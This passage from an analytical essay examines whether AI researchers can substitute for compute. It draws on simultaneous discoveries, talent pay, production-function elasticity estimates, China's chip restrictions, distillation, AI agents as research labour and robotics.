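| Matching images with captions at large scale | OpenAI's CLIP, January 2021 | Google's ALIGN, February 2021 | 5 weeks |
| Robots that predict short sequences of movements from demonstrations | Diffusion Policy, March 2023 | ALOHA, April 2023 | 7 weeks |
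| Openly described reinforcement learning for reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | days |

In each case, the second group must have begun before it could read the first group's paper. Both groups could build on the same earlier research and had enough compute to try the idea. If either group had not existed, the field would probably have had something similar within months.

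These cases are hand-picked, however, and the results were not identical. Facebook's translation system used convolutions, while Google's relied on attention alone, and Google's design was the one that others widely adopted. The two reasoning models also followed OpenAI's o1, which had already shown that the approach could work. All these groups consisted of highly skilled people, so their simultaneous discoveries suggest that one excellent team can replace another, but not that an average team could.

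Individual researchers therefore often contribute by making an advance happen sooner. If a researcher finds a way to halve the compute needed to train a model, and a rival would have found the same method six months later, the field gains six months of training with half the compute. Crediting her with the whole twofold efficiency gain overstates what the field would have lost without her.

### When researchers change employer

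Changes of employer could give some evidence of how much particular researchers matter. If a laboratory slows down after they leave and their new employer speeds up, their skills are a plausible cause. But researchers often join laboratories that are already growing, and a new employer may buy more chips at the same time, either of which could also explain the speed-up.

The founding of Anthropic shows why the effect of talent is hard to measure. In 2021, a group including several of the people behind GPT-3 left OpenAI to start the company. It released its first Claude models to the public in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Experienced people could evidently build a competitive laboratory within about two years. But the founders also raised hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for compute, and their departure did not stop OpenAI from producing the strongest model at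 the time.

Other labs can use published ideas without hiring the people who came up with them. OpenAI released the first GPT model in 2018, a year after the transformer paper, and none of that paper's eight authors worked on it. Unpublished knowledge is harder to copy. A researcher who has seen many methods fail can keep a new employer from repeating those experiments, which may save compute even if the researcher has no more original ideas.

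National figures are too broad to show such effects. Stanford HAI finds that the net movement of leading AI authors and inventors into the United States fell from an average of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. If these are monthly averages, even the 2022 peak would have added less than 2 per cent a year to the 220,520 already there. A slowdown of that size might take years to affect progress, or might not affect it at all.

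### What enormous pay offers show

In 2025, a few AI researchers received offers comparable to professional athletes' contracts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a small number of senior people could get such terms. The New York Times later reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

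These offers show that at least one company believed a few people could make a very large difference. They are better evidence about the importance of talent than survey answers are, because the company was risking its own money. But companies can be wrong, and they compete for the same few candidates, so the winning bid may come from the company that overestimates a candidate most.

High pay is also to be expected when each researcher directs a lot of compute. By the estimate given earlier, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for its own use in the first half of 2026. If one researcher made all of that compute 1 per cent more productive, the improvement would be worth $59 million over six months. At a university laboratory with a $1 million computing budget, the same improvement would be worth $10,000.

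The researcher's skill is the same in both cases, and only the budget differs. When the budget is large, a small advantage over the next-best candidate can therefore justify a huge difference in pay, even if that candidate would have found the same improvement a few months later. For the same reason, pay could collapse if laboratories cut their spending on compute, even if researchers were as able as before.

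A company may also pay for advantages that do little for the field as a whole. Hiring a rival's researcher can bring unpublished knowledge, weaken the rival and attract other recruits. If the researcher would have been equally productive in the old job, the move benefits the new employer without adding to overall progress.

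## Can more researchers make up for less compute?

More or better researchers can probably make up for a modest shortage of compute, but probably not for a tenfold shortage at the frontier. Direct evidence is scarce, and the main study of frontier laboratories supports opposite conclusions depending on how it measures compute. Limits on China's access to chips and the arrival of AI agents that do research provide two further tests, but in both cases several inputs changed at once.

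### Putting a number on substitution

The formula that Douglas and Verstyuk used assumes that extra researchers can always replace lost compute. A more general production function leaves that open:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, L is research labour, K is experiment compute, and a is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. The constant r sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Douglas and Verstyuk's formula is the special case with an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and a researcher without it adds nothing.

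Suppose a is 0.5 and a laboratory employs ten times as many researchers with the same compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or 1.8 times its old level. The last column of the table shows how many researchers the laboratory would need to keep its output steady if it lost half its compute.

| Elasticity | Output with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed if compute halves |
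|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 times | 1.5 times as many |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | no number is enough |
| 0 | no change | no number is enough |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double output. A laboratory that had lost half its compute could approach its old output by hiring more researchers, but never reach it.

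### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute should buy much more compute per employee. They therefore estimated:

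ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage, p is the price of a unit of compute and σ is the elasticity. The estimate of σ was 2.58, so each 1 per cent fall in the relative price of compute went with about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. With that elasticity and a = 0.5, ten times as many researchers would multiply output by 4.6.

Whitfill and Wu then redefined K as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its current models, because improving a very large model may require much larger trial runs than improving a small one. With this definition, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

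The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper relative to wages, while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of a FLOP halves while frontier models come to need ten times as many FLOPs, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, wages made up a shrinking share of the companies' spending. If K is raw compute, the companies shifted their spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. If K is frontier experiments, they spent a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, as they would if more researchers couldn't replace it.

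Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Allowing for errors in the data, the 95 per cent range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and roughly −0.9 to 0.7 for the second.

The first version has better data but fails an important check. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the companies' models to the regression should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The second version has a serious data problem. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of possible frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so this version has no real variation in its most important input. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong, and they don't choose between the two.

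### How much compute goes to experiments

The one-third assumption looks far too low for recent years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, so this other research cost about nine times as much as the final runs. The error would affect Whitfill and Wu's elasticities only if the ratio was wrong by a different factor in different years.

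The figure for OpenAI's budget comes from documents it showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to estimate the cost of the largest final run, for GPT-4.5, from the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). Even with the highest value for all three, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the budget, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most of the money went elsewhere.

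Smaller companies show the same pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used documents that two Chinese developers published when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video generator, whose training cost is very uncertain. All these figures are shares of spending. The share of FLOPs that went to experiments was probably lower than their share of spending, because chips are idle more often between trial runs than during a long final run.

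Spending shares also give a rough idea of compute's weight if the elasticity is about 1, as Douglas and Verstyuk assumed. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of Anthropic's projections, that the company had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, so compute's weight would be at least 59 per cent, excluding the cost of serving customers.

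The rise in compute's share of spending does not show that compute is irreplaceable, because the share would also rise if compute were a good substitute for researchers and had become cheaper.

### Compute and skill in vision research

An earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), estimated the weight of compute from research results instead of budgets. It analysed 136 results from two areas of computer vision, classifying photographs and locating objects in them, and related each model's improvement over earlier models to its compute and the skill of its authors.

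One study measured research teams' skill by training a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers. The network used the past records of each paper's authors to predict its citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. It reduced each team's record to a single number, which predicted over 55 per cent of the variation in those outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

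When locating objects and classifying photographs were analysed together, 1 per cent more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and 1 per cent more skill with about 0.3 per cent faster progress. Across all versions of the analysis, compute's implied share of an efficient research budget was 29 to 44 per cent, whereas equipment takes only 3 to 20 per cent in most US science and engineering. Compute's share was higher for locating objects than for classifying photographs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

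Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and skill, and their estimates were close to 1. At those values, a team with a tenth of the compute would need three to four times as much skill to make the same progress. This is hard to interpret in practice because the skill measure has no natural unit, so a team that scores four times as high may not be four times as good.

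Another limitation is that the study counts the compute used to train each published model but not the compute used for trial runs. Larger models are usually more accurate, so part of the effect comes directly from training the published model with more compute. The estimates therefore don't show whether researchers could do without experiments. They also end in 2021 and cover models far smaller than those frontier laboratories now train.

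### Limits on China's access to chips

The US restrictions on chip exports, which began in October 2022, look like an outside event that could provide a better test. If Chinese researchers kept pace with much less compute, ideas must have made up for some of the missing compute.

DeepSeek seemed to make up for less compute with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, about four months after OpenAI released an early version of o1. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports an estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1's training and a "speculative guesstimate" of ten times as much for o1. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so the tenfold saving is uncertain.

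Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Stanford's AI Index puts the performance gap at 2.7 per cent for 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), but a small gap in scores can correspond to several months of work.

The lag in months also depends on how one calculates it. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight (downloadable) models, many of them Chinese, have been 8 points and four months behind the best closed models. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that laboratories release models at irregular intervals. The lag therefore depends on whether an analyst compares a trailing model with the next frontier model above it, the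 next one below it, or a smooth trend.

By a rough calculation, a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good software would be seven to ten months behind them. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and software makes it 3.5 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year and takes about ten months to grow tenfold. With Ho's higher best guess for software progress, it takes seven months. The estimated lag is close to the observed average, so Chinese laboratories may have roughly matched US software without improving on it enough to make up for the missing compute.

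### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

The restrictions still left China with some advanced chips. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the rules began. Until October 2023, Nvidia could also legally sell China the H800, which Denain and Wu describe as having the same peak speed as the leading H100 but slower memory and connections. DeepSeek trained on H800s, so its success in January 2025 partly reflects chips it acquired before the rules became stricter.

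Some chips have probably entered China illegally. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

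Epoch AI therefore thinks the overall difference in compute between the two countries has probably not changed much, which would explain why the lag in capabilities has not changed much either. If so, the restrictions have not yet really tested whether researchers can make up for lost compute. The test may become more informative over the next few years, as US companies finish data centres with millions of chips each. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening.

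### How laboratories with less compute keep up

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho considers three ways companies with less compute could catch up: inventing better methods, copying their rivals' methods, and training on their rivals' output.

He doubts that companies with less compute will invent better methods faster. Companies with more compute can test more ideas, and some methods save more compute at larger scale. These companies also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The transformer and the first reasoning models both came from companies with a lot of compute. Still, a shortage can push researchers to take risks on efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced some widely admired ones.

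Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing one, and it can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a company that learns a method on the day a rival's model comes out still needs perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. Large companies also learn from small ones by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

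Companies that copy should also need fewer experiments and could then spend more of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive.

Ho thinks that distillation helps the most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges. Ho notes that this may have given MiniMax about 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. The table shows the results when DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME and MATH both test mathematics, but AIME is harder. GPQA tests advanced science.

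| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model achieved 86 per cent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME. Judging distillation by a single easy benchmark can therefore make it look much more effective than it is.

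Ho guesses from broader evidence that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but not enough to close a tenfold gap. The saving comes from another company's compute rather than from researchers, and it would shrink if that company stopped selling access to its best models.

### AI agents as research labour

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little help, can add research labour much faster than a company can hire people. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures. The company also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

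Most other evidence on agents also comes from the companies that sell them or from their users. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several such figures. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain at 1.4- to 2-fold. Anthropic also reports that each engineer now adds about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more research.

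Cunningham and colleagues use the figure from Anthropic's survey to ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without any growth in human labour or compute. Better models make research more productive, research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training gives better models. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (gain in research per gain in capability) × (gain in capability per gain in efficiency)

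Progress would accelerate by itself if the product were above 1. They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one point is worth an efficiency gain of about 15 per cent. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point would therefore have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

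The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. If the gain was only twofold, it is about 4 per cent per point.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. If efficiency improves tenfold instead of threefold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. Anthropic's self-reported gain would then be high enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain would not. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and add that the benefit of each extra point is probably rising.

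An outside measure shows no acceleration yet. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. Agents may have helped sustain that rate as improvements became harder to find, but the index alone can't show whether they did.

### Why agents are a weak test so far

Agents are not a good test of whether research labour can substitute for compute, because compute has grown quickly too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Suppose that agents quadruple a laboratory's research labour while its experiment compute triples. With a = 0.5, output rises 3-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0 and 3.5-fold if labour and compute are perfect substitutes. That difference would be very hard to detect.

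Agents also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that its staff used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip that is running an agent is unavailable for experiments, so a company can't add this kind of labour without using more compute or running fewer experiments.

Adding AI agents may not increase research output proportionally. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for parallel workers duplicating one another's efforts and for tasks that only people can do. Those tasks limit the whole project's progress if other tasks can't substitute for them. The model excludes shortages of experiment compute by design, so it can't show whether agents would overcome such a shortage.

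A clearer test may come if compute growth slows. Epoch AI argues that the industry would have to build computing capacity even faster to continue the current scaling, although its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If progress held up while compute grew more slowly and AI agents did more of the research, that would be good evidence that research effort can substitute for compute.

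Laboratories could study now whether more researchers can make up for less compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Would the result carry over to robotics?

Robotics research needs time on physical robots as well as labour and compute. Even if researchers and compute were perfect substitutes, a shortage of robot time could limit how much either contributes to progress.

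Small improvements are especially slow to confirm. Two sizes of Xiaomi's model, described earlier, succeeded in 75 and 79 per cent of attempts. A researcher would need about 1,700 trials of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. At five minutes per trial, one robot running continuously would take about six days per model. More robots would shorten this, but someone has to buy them, repair them and put the objects back after each attempt.

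*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity among the factors that determine how quickly a feedback loop takes effect. Physical trials would lengthen this delay in robotics, though the paper describes AI research in general and applies to robots only by analogy.

In robotics, the answer probably depends on the task. Simulation works well for walking, so extra researchers or agents could be almost as useful there as they are in software. They would probably help less with cloth, food and precise assembly, which still need tests on real robots.

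Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect any acceleration from AI agents to come first in tasks that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, and later in less self-contained work.
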